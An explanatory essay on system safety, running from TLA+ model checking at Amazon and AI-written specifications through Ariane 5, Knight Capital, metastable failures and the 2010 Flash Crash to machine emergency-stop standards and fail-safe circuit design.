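Engineers at Amazon have used this method since 2011. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) reports that they had applied TLA+ to ten large systems, including DynamoDB. The engineer who designed DynamoDB's methods for copying data and surviving faults had already tested them on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. He had also written informal proofs. The model checker then found that data could be lost if a particular series of failures and recovery steps interleaved with other work. The bug had escaped design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing, and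 the shortest sequence that led to it had 35 steps.

In another case, the engineers already knew about a bug that had surfaced only after months of testing, and the checker found it in seconds. The team had designed and reviewed a fix, but when an engineer added it to the model, a different sequence of events triggered the same bug.

Newcombe and colleagues advocated the method and did not compare it with putting the same effort into another approach. However, two of them independently wrote quite different models of one algorithm and found the same bug, which suggests that the results did not depend much on who wrote the model.

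Model checking covers only the model of a system, not its running code. According to Newcombe and colleagues, engineers new to TLA+ usually ask how anyone knows that the running code matches the checked design, and the answer is that nobody does. This mattered at Amazon in October 2025, when, according to Craig Howard, the original design was correct but the code no longer matched it. Brooker and Desai describe a tool Amazon has had since 2023 that compares the logs of running systems with their models. It works only for systems that have a model, and it checks only events that actually occur.

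People had wondered why TLA+ did not prevent the 2025 AWS outage. In *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage*, a discussion on the TLA+ mailing list, Felipe Oliveira Carvalho replied that using TLA+ in DynamoDB did not mean checking everything with it. Another participant quoted Amazon's 2022 paper on DynamoDB, according to which engineers had specified its core replication protocol in TLA+. The race condition was in the automation that managed DNS records, which probably looked too simple to need a specification.

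Engineers' assumptions about a system's surroundings also limit what model checking can cover. If they specify that a process keeps its memory unless it restarts, the check does not cover a machine whose memory becomes corrupted. The checker needs a finite model too, typically with a few processes and a few messages. Engineers usually trust that a bug would appear in a model that small, but the check does not prove it.

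Some failures do not break any invariant. In a metastable failure, every component may work as specified while customers wait indefinitely. Newcombe and colleagues knew of no feasible way to predict this kind of overload from a model. Ten years later, Brooker and Desai still described the tools for this as early-stage, though Amazon now uses simulations to study the problem.

A proof can go further than a model check, because it can cover infinitely many cases and sometimes the code itself. Littlewood and Strigini thought in 1993 that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that there were no such problems yet. Amazon has since proved security properties of Cedar, a language for access permissions. But the proofs cover a version of Cedar written for that purpose. Engineers test the version customers use by comparing it with the proven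 one.

### Two models of the October 2025 race

*Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker* (Younas, 2025), published within days of AWS's account of the outage, models the race condition in Spin, another model checker. The model has one Planner and two Enactors, and its invariant is that no process may delete the active plan. Spin found essentially the sequence that caused the outage, in which the faster Enactor's clean-up deletes a plan that the slower one has just made active.

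One run of the checker stored 23,201 distinct states before reporting a violation, and 11,239 of its steps led back to states it had already stored. This is trivial work for a computer. But Younas points out that he had hindsight and had to guess at the internal details. The hard part would have been deciding, before October 2025, to model the DNS automation at all and to write down that particular invariant.

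In *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, Demirbas (2025) asked ChatGPT to translate Younas's model into TLA+. The translation treated all of an Enactor's work on a plan as one indivisible action. No other Enactor could act partway through, so the race could not occur and a check of that model would have passed. Demirbas split the action into three steps (receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up), and the race appeared immediately.

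Both versions look like reasonable descriptions of an Enactor. They differ only in the assumption that mattered, and a reader who saw only the words "model checked" would not know which version the engineers had used.

### Specifications written by AI

Writing a formal model used to take experts weeks or months, so most systems never had one. Language models could change that, but the evidence so far is mixed. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 language models on writing TLA+ specifications from plain-English descriptions. With the best of four prompting methods, 8.6% of attempts by 25 open-weight models passed the model checker.

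That figure probably understates what current systems can do. The study tested its five proprietary models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, with only one prompting method, and every attempt by the open-weight models using that method failed. According to a note to the results, such complete failures were due to missing modules and directory conflicts, so some may reflect the test set-up rather than the quality of the specifications.

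Passing the checker is also a weak standard, because a model in which nothing happens satisfies almost any invariant. *TLA-Prover* (2026) therefore recommends mutation testing, in which researchers deliberately introduce errors into a specification and see whether the check then fails.

*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) got much better results by giving AI agents both the code of existing systems and tools to check their own work. The agents write a TLA+ model and invariants, then run the real program and compare its behaviour with the model. If the model excludes something the program did, the agents correct the model. They could pass this check with a model that allows everything, so they also have to run the model checker, which rejects models that allow forbidden states. When the checker finds a violation, the agents try to reproduce it in the real code.

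Using Claude Opus 4.8 in its default configuration, Specula found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, all reproduced in code. Cheng and colleagues had reported 89 of them, and developers had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. These results are strong evidence that the method finds real faults, but they give no estimate of how many it missed.

The invariants remain the weak point because programmers seldom write them down, so the agents have to infer them from code, comments, tests and bug reports. Cheng and colleagues warn that AI models tend to apply textbook rules even when a system breaks them on purpose. MongoDB, for example, can be set to report data as committed once most of its servers hold it in memory, before they have saved it to disk. Whether that is a fault depends on what the operator has promised customers, which the agents can't learn from the code.

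### Ariane 5 flight 501

A component can meet its specification and still cause a disaster if the specification was written for a different system. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began because of software that had worked on Ariane 4. An inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions published its report that July.

The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. One of its functions aligned the system before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the crew could quickly resume an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 did not need it to run after lift-off, but the engineers kept this behavior because they preferred not to change software that worked.

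During alignment, the program converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit one, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. The engineers had identified seven such conversions that could overflow. To save computing time, they protected only four, reasoning that the other three values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was true for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number overflowed.

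The specification required the computer to report the failure and shut down after such an error. Its backup, which ran the same software, had shut down for the same reason 72 milliseconds earlier. The main unit sent a diagnostic pattern to the rocket's flight computer, which interpreted it as flight data and turned the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket veered off course, began to break up and destroyed itself.

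The designers had planned for random hardware faults, where it makes sense to shut down the faulty unit and switch to a backup. But the backup was identical, so it gave no protection against a design fault. Shutting down was also the wrong response for this component because the rocket could not fly without it. The board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimate.

A more realistic test would probably have found the fault. The specification of the reference system did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, and nobody tested the equipment with that trajectory before the flight. In the full simulations, software replaced the real unit. When investigators later ran the unit's actual software with the Ariane 5 trajectory, it failed as it had in flight. Designers could therefore have anticipated this state, as is true of many states that look unforeseeable afterwards.

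### Unknown unsafe scenarios

Automated driving has a standard for this problem. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the intended function is inadequate, which engineers call the safety of the intended functionality. A lift that holds its doors open on a smoky floor would be an example if lifts were cars. The standard divides driving scenarios according to whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour:

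| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car handles them acceptably | Developers change the design or restrict where the car may drive |
| Unknown | Harmless surprises | "Unknown unsafe" scenarios |

("Unknown unsafe" is the wording of a preliminary edition from 2019. The 2022 edition calls these scenarios unknown and hazardous.)

Developers look for unknown unsafe scenarios through analysis, simulation and road tests. Once they find one, they can deal with it. They cannot count the ones they have not found, so the standard's goal is evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

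In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were as safe as American drivers, who had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This is the 3/t rule with miles in place of hours. Robotaxi fleets can now cover distances of that order, but their developers keep changing the software, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

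The inputs to learned components are harder to specify. The light beam in a lift doorway is either broken or unbroken, and a designer can write a rule for each case. A colour image with a million pixels has more possible values than anyone could list, and nobody can write an exact rule for which of them show a pedestrian. Developers instead collect labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts the program until it classifies them well. These images replace a specification, but they do not define the correct answer for an image unlike any of them.

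An Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she walked a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The software alternated between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and after each change it predicted her path without using her earlier movements. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Engineers can add such a provision once they know they need it. Training on more images may also help with cases nobody has listed, but it is hard to say which ones.

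### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in systems that combine complex interaction with tight coupling. In complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways that are unfamiliar, unplanned and hard to see while they are happening. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so directly that there is little slack or time to intervene. Complex interactions produce combinations of failures that nobody foresaw, and tight coupling lets them spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called these accidents normal because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

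Perrow also warned that safety devices can add complexity. Amazon's outage supports this, since the record meant to make rollback easy kept the Enactors from repairing the damage.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity supply to learn why some organisations doing dangerous work had so few accidents. They attributed the good records to constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of reporting small errors. In their 1987 study of carriers, they found that authority moved to whoever could see the problem. Even the most junior sailor on the flight deck who noticed a danger had to suspend flight operations, without first asking a superior.

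The two theories are difficult to test against each other. Nobody has an agreed measure of complexity or coupling, and a supporter of Perrow's theory can say that any safe system has not had its accident yet. The Berkeley group studied organisations that were already successful, so it could not show that others with the same habits had avoided accidents. Scott Sagan compared the theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the Berkeley view to do better, but he found many near-accidents that fitted Perrow's theory, including some in which safety devices contributed to the danger.

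Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, treats safety as a problem of control in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). A system has to obey certain constraints, such as never firing a strong beam without the target in place, and an accident happens when nothing enforces one of them. She objects to the Berkeley group's emphasis on reliability because a system can be unsafe even when every component is reliable, as on Ariane 5. She also finds Perrow too pessimistic, because engineers can often identify and enforce a constraint without predicting every sequence of events that might violate it.

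In Amazon's race condition, for example, a rule against deleting the active plan would have kept the addresses in place no matter what delayed the Enactor.

The theories differ in what they imply for recovery controls. Perrow's theory supports looser coupling, so that operators can pause one part of a system without bringing down the rest and have time to think before restarting it. Where designers cannot loosen the coupling and an accident would be catastrophic, he would abandon the system rather than add another safety device, a position he took against nuclear power. The Berkeley studies suggest that a kill switch does little good if the person who sees the danger has to ask permission to use it or has never practised using it.

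On Leveson's account, a kill switch is itself a controller and can fail in the same ways as any other. It may fail to act when it should, act when stopping is dangerous, act too late to help, or act for too short a time. Designers have to specify when stopping is safe and give the person or program making the decision accurate information about the system's state. Ariane 5's reference system shut down as specified, but its designers had not asked what the rocket would do without that system.

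## Why does a fast control loop make an unforeseen state more dangerous?

Leveson's point that a kill switch can act too late matters most when the system is fast. Suppose a clerk misreads a rule and sends out a wrong refund of $10 every five minutes. If a supervisor stops the refunds after an hour, the mistake has cost $120. If a program makes the same mistake 100 times a second, it loses $3.6 million in that hour. To limit the loss to $120, someone would have to stop the program within 0.12 seconds, and most people need longer than that to press a button when a light comes on.

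### Harm before the stop

A simple model gives the harm that a faulty system does before it halts:

H = r × (t_detect + t_decide + t_stop)

The total harm from a fault is the harm done per minute multiplied by the time it takes to notice the fault, decide to halt the system, and bring it to a halt. A faster control loop repeats the faulty action more often, which raises the harm done per minute. It doesn't help an operator notice the fault or decide sooner, so the total harm grows in proportion to the loop's speed.

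The model assumes that r stays constant, so it understates the harm when errors compound. If r starts at r₀ and grows continuously at a rate g, the harm after a total time T is

H = (r₀ / g) × (e^(gT) − 1)

If r doubles every ten minutes, the harm over 45 minutes is about seven times what it would be if r stayed constant. A faster response also helps more, since halving the 45 minutes cuts the harm by 83% instead of 50%.

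The model also leaves out harm that continues after the stop, and it is of little use when a single action does the damage. The Therac-25 delivered its overdoses in less than a second, so only a device that prevented the beam from firing could have helped. But the model overstates harm that has a limit, such as withdrawals from an account that soon runs out of money.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

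Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an enforcement order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the fault to a feature called Power Peg. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left it on the servers of its order router, SMARS. The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. While Power Peg was in use, it counted the shares already traded and stopped once the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

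In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would begin on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched on older code called Power Peg. This would have been safe if the new code had replaced Power Peg on every server. Knight began installing it on 27 July, a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

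When the market opened, the flag switched on the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. This unanticipated state did not depend on unlucky timing. The eighth server had no working count, so it kept sending orders to the exchanges for customer requests it had already filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that those requests were complete but did not pass the information to the router.

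The 212 customer orders that went through Power Peg produced over 4 million completed trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 per order. By the time the router stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in another 74.

That averages about 1,500 executions a second and $10 million of eventual losses a minute. The loss figure is only a rough guide to r, because Knight still held the positions after the router stopped, and price changes could still alter the final loss.

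Knight could have detected the problem before the market opened. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the 9:30 opening, one of its internal systems sent 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them.

Even without the e-mails, senior staff noticed that something was wrong as soon as trading began, because a large position was building up in an account that the firm used for unmatched trades and other purposes. They could not easily tell where the position came from. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits it was supposed to help them enforce, and fell behind in heavy trading, when it gave inaccurate figures.

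Knight therefore seems to have spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do. It had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Orders with the reused flag kept arriving, and those servers began to run Power Peg as well. Knight had restored an earlier version of its software without changing the orders going into it. The SEC does not say when this happened or how much it added to the loss. If the servers had equal shares of the orders, the attempted repair could have made r up to eight times as large.

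Amazon's engineers did the opposite in October 2025, stopping their DNS automation before they knew exactly what the race condition was. Stopping was easier for them because DNS records stay as they are when the automation stops. If Knight had stopped its system, its customers would have had to wait or trade elsewhere, but that would have cost Knight far less than the $10 million a minute it was losing.

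An automatic halt would have removed the decision. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions were building up, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, to a final $6.65 billion. Even at a tenth of that speed, the account would have passed its limit within ten seconds. Under the simple model, a halt that then took a full minute to work would have kept the loss to about $10 million.

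Knight already had such a halt for some of one trading group's strategies, which shut down automatically when they exceeded set limits on profit and loss. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

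Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013). By then, Knight's parent company had merged with another trading firm.

### Is the enforcement order an accident analysis?

In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, John Allspaw, an engineer who works on large websites, argues that nobody should use the SEC's order to explain the accident or prevent another. A regulator only has to show where a firm departed from the rules. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, and American trading has no independent accident investigator like the one for aviation.

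Allspaw mainly objects that the order lists what people failed to do without explaining why their actions made sense to them. The order gives no reason for moving the counting function in 2005. It also doesn't say how many automated messages staff usually received, so a reader can't judge how easy the 97 e-mails were to miss. He warns that the size of a loss affects how people judge the decisions made before it. If Knight had taken the same precautions and lost $1,000, few people would have called them reckless. Knight removed the new code, and he thinks most engineers would likewise try the last working version after a bad release.

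This is a fair objection to drawing conclusions about Knight's staff from the order. It applies less to the calculation above, which relies on the number of trades, the duration and the loss.

Allspaw goes too far when he says that the section on capital limits has little value for explanation or prevention. It describes a $2 million limit that was not connected to anything. Knight could have connected it without foreseeing Power Peg, the missed server or any other particular fault, so the criticism does not depend on hindsight in the way that "someone should have read the e-mails" does. Allspaw does agree with the SEC about speed. The SEC wrote that risk controls must keep pace with automated trading because speed can turn a manageable error into an extreme event, and he thinks this may be the order's most valuable statement on safety.

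### How delay makes a loop unstable

Knight's router received no information about whether it had already filled an order. Even a control loop that measures its results can cause trouble if the measurements arrive late.

Let x(t) be the number of degrees by which a room is too warm at step t. At each step, a heating and cooling system measures the error and corrects k times that amount:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t)

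With k = 1.2 the system overcorrects by a fifth, so each error is a fifth of the last one and has the opposite sign. The room soon settles. Now suppose the system has to use the previous reading:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

In the table, the room is at the right temperature until something makes it ten degrees too warm at step 0.

| Step | Current reading, k = 1.2 | Previous reading, k = 1.2 | Previous reading, k = 0.25 |
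|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | −0.08 | −14 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −11.6 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 19.1 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 12.9 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −10.1 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0.00 | −25.5 | 0.2 |

The damage in the third column begins between steps 2 and 3. The room is already two degrees too cold, but the system is still using the reading from step 1, when the room was ten degrees too warm, so it removes another 12 degrees. From then on it keeps correcting errors that no longer exist, and the swings grow by a factor of √1.2, or about 10%, at each step.

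This loop settles for any k between 0 and 2 if its readings are current. If they are one step old, it settles only if k is below 1, and if they are 30 steps old, the limit falls to about 0.05. The loop can still settle with old readings if its corrections are small, as the last column shows, but it then takes longer to correct the error.

The effect of a measurement delay depends on how many times the control loop acts during it. A 30-second sensor lag hardly affects a loop that acts every ten minutes, but it puts the measurements 30 steps behind in a loop that acts every second. Speeding up a control loop without speeding up its measurements can therefore make a stable system unstable, even though every part works as before.

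*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident of this kind at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A control loop called the cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers active. Each active server sent it a regular heartbeat signal. If a server's heartbeats stopped, the manager put that server to sleep and woke another. Putting a server to sleep was quick, but waking one took much longer.

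One day several servers crashed, and the extra work overloaded the others so much that they missed their heartbeats. The manager put them to sleep before their replacements had started. When the replacements started, there were too few to handle the work, so they missed their heartbeats too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed machines had recovered.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a new manager that gives priority to waking servers and treats each order to sleep as provisional. They proved that a model of it always recovers, without needing to know that busy servers miss heartbeats. The proof assumes that servers stop being overloaded as soon as enough of them are active, but real servers with a backlog may stay overloaded for longer.

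Another incident they cite involved temperature, which software designers rarely include in their models. After the air conditioning failed, a server overheated and a thermal control loop put it to sleep. The load balancer treated the sleeping server as idle and assigned it more work, which kept it hot. Each control loop made a sensible correction for the one thing it measured.

### Overloads that outlast their cause

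These were metastable failures, like the one that kept Amazon's lease managers busy without progress in 2025. The more common form is a lasting overload. Engineers had called such failures retry storms or death spirals, among other names, before *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) described them in a single framework. Brooker (2021) welcomed the attention but thought the paper overstated its novelty, because control engineers and others already knew these problems well.

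For example, a server might be able to handle 100 requests a second and normally receive 80. If a customer's computer gets no answer within five seconds, it resends the request, up to twice. If a burst of interest then raises demand to 200 requests a second, the queue grows by 100 every second.

If the burst ends within five seconds, no request waits long enough to time out. The server has spare capacity for 20 requests a second and clears the backlog in less than half a minute. But if the burst lasts a minute, at least 6,000 requests are queued by the end, and a new request waits at least a minute.

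When the burst ends, new requests return to 80 a second. Each one times out, so the customer's computer sends it twice more, and the server receives 80 × 3 = 240 requests a second. It can handle only 100, so the queue grows by 140 every second. The server spends all its time answering requests whose senders have stopped waiting. The retries alone are enough to keep it overloaded.

To recover, the operator can shed load, which means turning some requests away. The table is based on the assumptions that refusing a request takes the server no effort and that refused customers do not try again.

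| New requests accepted per second | Total with two retries each | Effect on the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 240 | grows by 140 a second |
| 50 | 150 | grows by 50 a second |
| 30 | 90 | shrinks by 10 a second |
| 0 | 0 | shrinks by 100 a second |

The operator has to cut the load from 80 requests a second to below 100/3, or about 33. Cutting it to 50 is not enough, even though the server could easily handle 50 on an ordinary day. Once the wait is under five seconds again, the retries stop and the operator can let all 80 back in. Switching off the retries would also work, since the server would then receive only 80 requests a second and could clear its queue at 20 a second. Adding capacity would work only if it brought the total above 240 a second.

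*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this threshold. A system cannot suffer a metastable failure if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the largest factor by which the failure can multiply the work. If the failure also reduces capacity, the operator has to divide by the factor of that reduction as well. Above the threshold, the system is vulnerable, though it works normally until something overloads it for too long.

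Operators run vulnerable systems on purpose, because limiting a server to 33 requests a second would leave two-thirds of its capacity idle. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can answer 300 requests a second. Its operator adds a cache, a fast store of recent answers, that handles 90% of requests, so together they can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database.

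The threshold is a worst case, and a smaller cut may be enough. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs et al., 2025) reports a simulation of a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 9.5. Each request timed out after nine seconds and could be retried up to three times. The load then doubled to about 20 requests a second for 200 seconds. Ten minutes after the load returned to normal, the queue was still full.

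The formula gives a safe load of 10/4 = 2.5 requests a second for this server, but it recovered quickly when Alvaro and colleagues limited arrivals to 8 a second. This was probably because its queue held about 100 requests, which took ten seconds to clear, only slightly longer than the nine-second timeout. A small cut in arrivals brought the wait back under the timeout, and the retries died away.

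A server with spare capacity can still fail to recover from a temporary overload. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can handle 10 requests a second but normally receives 5, with a five-second timeout and up to five retries. The load then rises to 15 requests a second for ten minutes. When the queue could hold 150 requests, the server had not recovered by the end of the simulation, half an hour later. It did recover when the queue could hold only 35. At 10 requests a second, a queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, which is longer than the timeout, while a queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds. The shorter queue turns more requests away, but the server answers the ones it accepts before they time out.

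Load shedding, or refusing some requests, is the standard response, but Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is scheduling, that is, when customers' computers send retries and which requests the server handles first. By their analysis, a retry storm cannot sustain itself if the computers wait longer before each new attempt, or if the server handles first attempts before retries. Either change has to be in place before the trouble starts, though. During an outage, an operator can usually refuse requests at once but can seldom reprogram other people's computers.

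Huang and colleagues also searched hundreds of public incident reports for such failures. They studied 22 failures at 11 organisations, including one case from inside Twitter. At least four of Amazon Web Services' 15 major outages in the previous decade were of this type. Retries sustained more than half of the 22 failures, and engineers shed load to recover from more than half. One outage at IBM lasted over three days. The reports often left out details, so some cases are uncertain. Companies also seldom publish reports on minor outages, which probably biases the survey towards long ones.

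Engineers often began by repairing the trigger, for instance by rolling back a faulty configuration. That is enough if the overload has not yet become self-sustaining. Once it has, they also have to break the feedback loop, and without a model of the loop they cannot know how much load to shed. At Twitter, a heavy-traffic test made a queue grow, and the longer queue used more memory. The program then spent more time reclaiming memory, which slowed its work and lengthened the queue further. Engineers shed load three times, but the share of successful requests stayed below target for many minutes, until they restarted the service.

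In the harm model, a metastable failure makes t_stop much longer once a deadline has passed. In the example of the server with 80 requests a second, an operator who ends the burst within five seconds can be sure that nothing more is needed. Few people could even read an alert in that time, so the protection has to be automatic.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The feedback can also run through programs owned by different companies, so no single operator can stop it. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) collects their preliminary findings from May and full findings from 30 September.

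The staff's explanation centres on an investor who wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth over $4 billion in all. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the investor used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, so the rule looks cautious. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the first contracts and then began reselling them. This raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster.

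As a rough model, suppose each contract the program sells leads to c contracts of trading in the next minute. The program then sells another 0.09 × c contracts. If c is more than about 11, each sale leads to more than one further sale, and the selling speeds up by itself. *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, a timeline by SIFMA, the American securities industry's association, reports that 140,000 contracts changed hands in the three minutes after 2:41 p.m., while traders reducing their holdings sold about 2,000. These figures don't give a value for c, but they suggest that trading volume far exceeded real demand.

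Between 2:32 and 2:45, the program sold about 35,000 contracts. By 2:45:28, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic safeguard, Stop Logic, then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds to prevent a cascade of further falls. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

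The pause probably helped by giving other traders time to place buy orders before the next sale pushed the price down again. It probably didn't help by slowing the investor's program, because it lasted only five seconds and the program measured volume over a full minute. With only one event, nobody can rule out that the price would have recovered anyway, but the recovery began so soon after the pause that coincidence seems unlikely.

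The pause applied only to the E-mini, and the disruption spread to individual shares. SIFMA's timeline shows that many firms' trading systems had also paused automatically in response to falling prices. These pauses protected the individual firms but together removed many of the remaining buyers and sellers. SEC and CFTC staff counted more than 20,000 trades, across over 300 securities, at prices more than 60% away from what the securities had been worth moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. By the close, the main indices were down about 3% from the day before.

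Pengelly reported in *Preventing a repeat of the flash crash* that not everyone accepted the staff's explanation. Emphasis differed somewhat even within the CFTC. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Commissioner Chilton found "no one culprit" and noted that the European debt crisis had unsettled the market all day and that buyers were already scarce when the large sale began. In 2015, American prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his home in London, of contributing to the crash with large orders that he intended to cancel. People still dispute whether his orders had much effect.

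Some of this disagreement is about which event to call the cause. The crash might not have happened without both a nervous market and the sale of 75,000 contracts. In terms of metastable failures, the market was vulnerable, the sale was a plausible trigger, and the traders' programs supplied the feedback. The exchange's safeguard reacted to prices, so it could pause trading without waiting for an explanation, which the regulators' staff took almost five months to publish.

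## How does an emergency stop work, and what makes it dependable?

The exchange's five-second pause in 2010 was an emergency stop for a market. Machine builders have developed more detailed rules for such stops, because a press or a robot arm can crush someone in a fraction of a second. Most of their rules for the red stop button also suit software, but some of the button's protections are easy to lose in software.

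### Stop categories and stopping distance

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021), usually cited as IEC 60204-1, is the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. It sets out three categories of stop, which DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, explains in a guide to motor controls. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), usually cited as ISO 13850, sets the rules for emergency stops and allows only the first two.

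| Stop category | What the machine does | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cuts power to its motors at once | yes |
| 1 | brakes under control, then cuts power | yes |
| 2 | brakes under control and keeps power on | no |

A motor that still has power can move again if its controller sends a wrong command, and a faulty controller may have caused the emergency. An emergency stop must therefore end with the power off. A Category 2 stop, which leaves the power on, suits ordinary pauses, such as measuring a workpiece during set-up, when cutting the power would lose the machine's exact position.

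Both standards are current, but new editions may follow. ISO began a periodic review of its 2015 text in October 2025. The IEC standard is at edition 6.1, which combines a 2016 text with a 2021 amendment and should stay stable until 2027. A seventh edition is in development, according to a catalogue entry for IEC's *Amendment 1* (2021).

No machine stops instantly. Suppose a robot arm moves at v = 2 metres per second, its brakes take t = 0.1 seconds to respond, and they then slow it at a = 10 metres per second squared. The distance it travels after someone presses the button is

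d = v × t + v² / (2a) = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 metres

The first term is the distance covered before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance. The table changes one condition at a time.

| Condition | Before braking | While slowing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| as above | 0.2 m | 0.2 m | 0.4 m |
| response takes 0.2 s | 0.4 m | 0.2 m | 0.6 m |
| arm moves at 4 m/s | 0.4 m | 0.8 m | 1.2 m |
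| no brakes, and friction slows the arm at 2 m/s² | 0.2 m | 1.0 m | 1.2 m |

The last row shows a category 0 stop, which cuts the power at once, on an arm without a mechanical brake. The arm travels three times as far as it would in a category 1 stop. According to DGUV, designers have to choose between the two categories for each machine, and the deciding factor is how long the machine takes to come to rest.

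A category 1 stop relies on the motor's electronics to slow the machine, so the braking can weaken or disappear if they fail. Some controllers cut the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the machine has slowed. Others monitor the speed throughout the stop and cut the power as soon as the machine deviates from the planned deceleration, so they respond to such a fault sooner. Where people work close to rollers that could pull them in, the machine may also need a mechanical brake.

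The calculation leaves out the time before someone presses the button. If a person takes one second to notice the danger and press the button, the arm travels another two metres. This is one reason ISO 13850 treats the emergency stop as an addition to guards and other safeguards, not as a substitute for them.

### The circuit behind the button

If an emergency stop worked by sending a current to the brakes when someone pressed the button, nobody would notice a broken wire until they pressed the button in an emergency and nothing happened.

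Machine builders wire an emergency stop so that a current flows through the button all the time and holds the motor's power switch on. Pressing the button interrupts the current, which turns the power switch off. A broken wire, a loose plug or a dead power supply also interrupts the current, so each of these faults stops the machine instead of disabling the button unnoticed. Engineers call this the closed-circuit current principle. Many brakes work the same way, as DGUV explains, with springs that press the brake on and electricity, air or oil pressure that holds it off.

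The drawback is that a loose plug can halt a production line unnecessarily. The principle also works only if the machine is safe without power. DGUV states this assumption for the circuits in its guide and treats suspended loads separately because they can fall.

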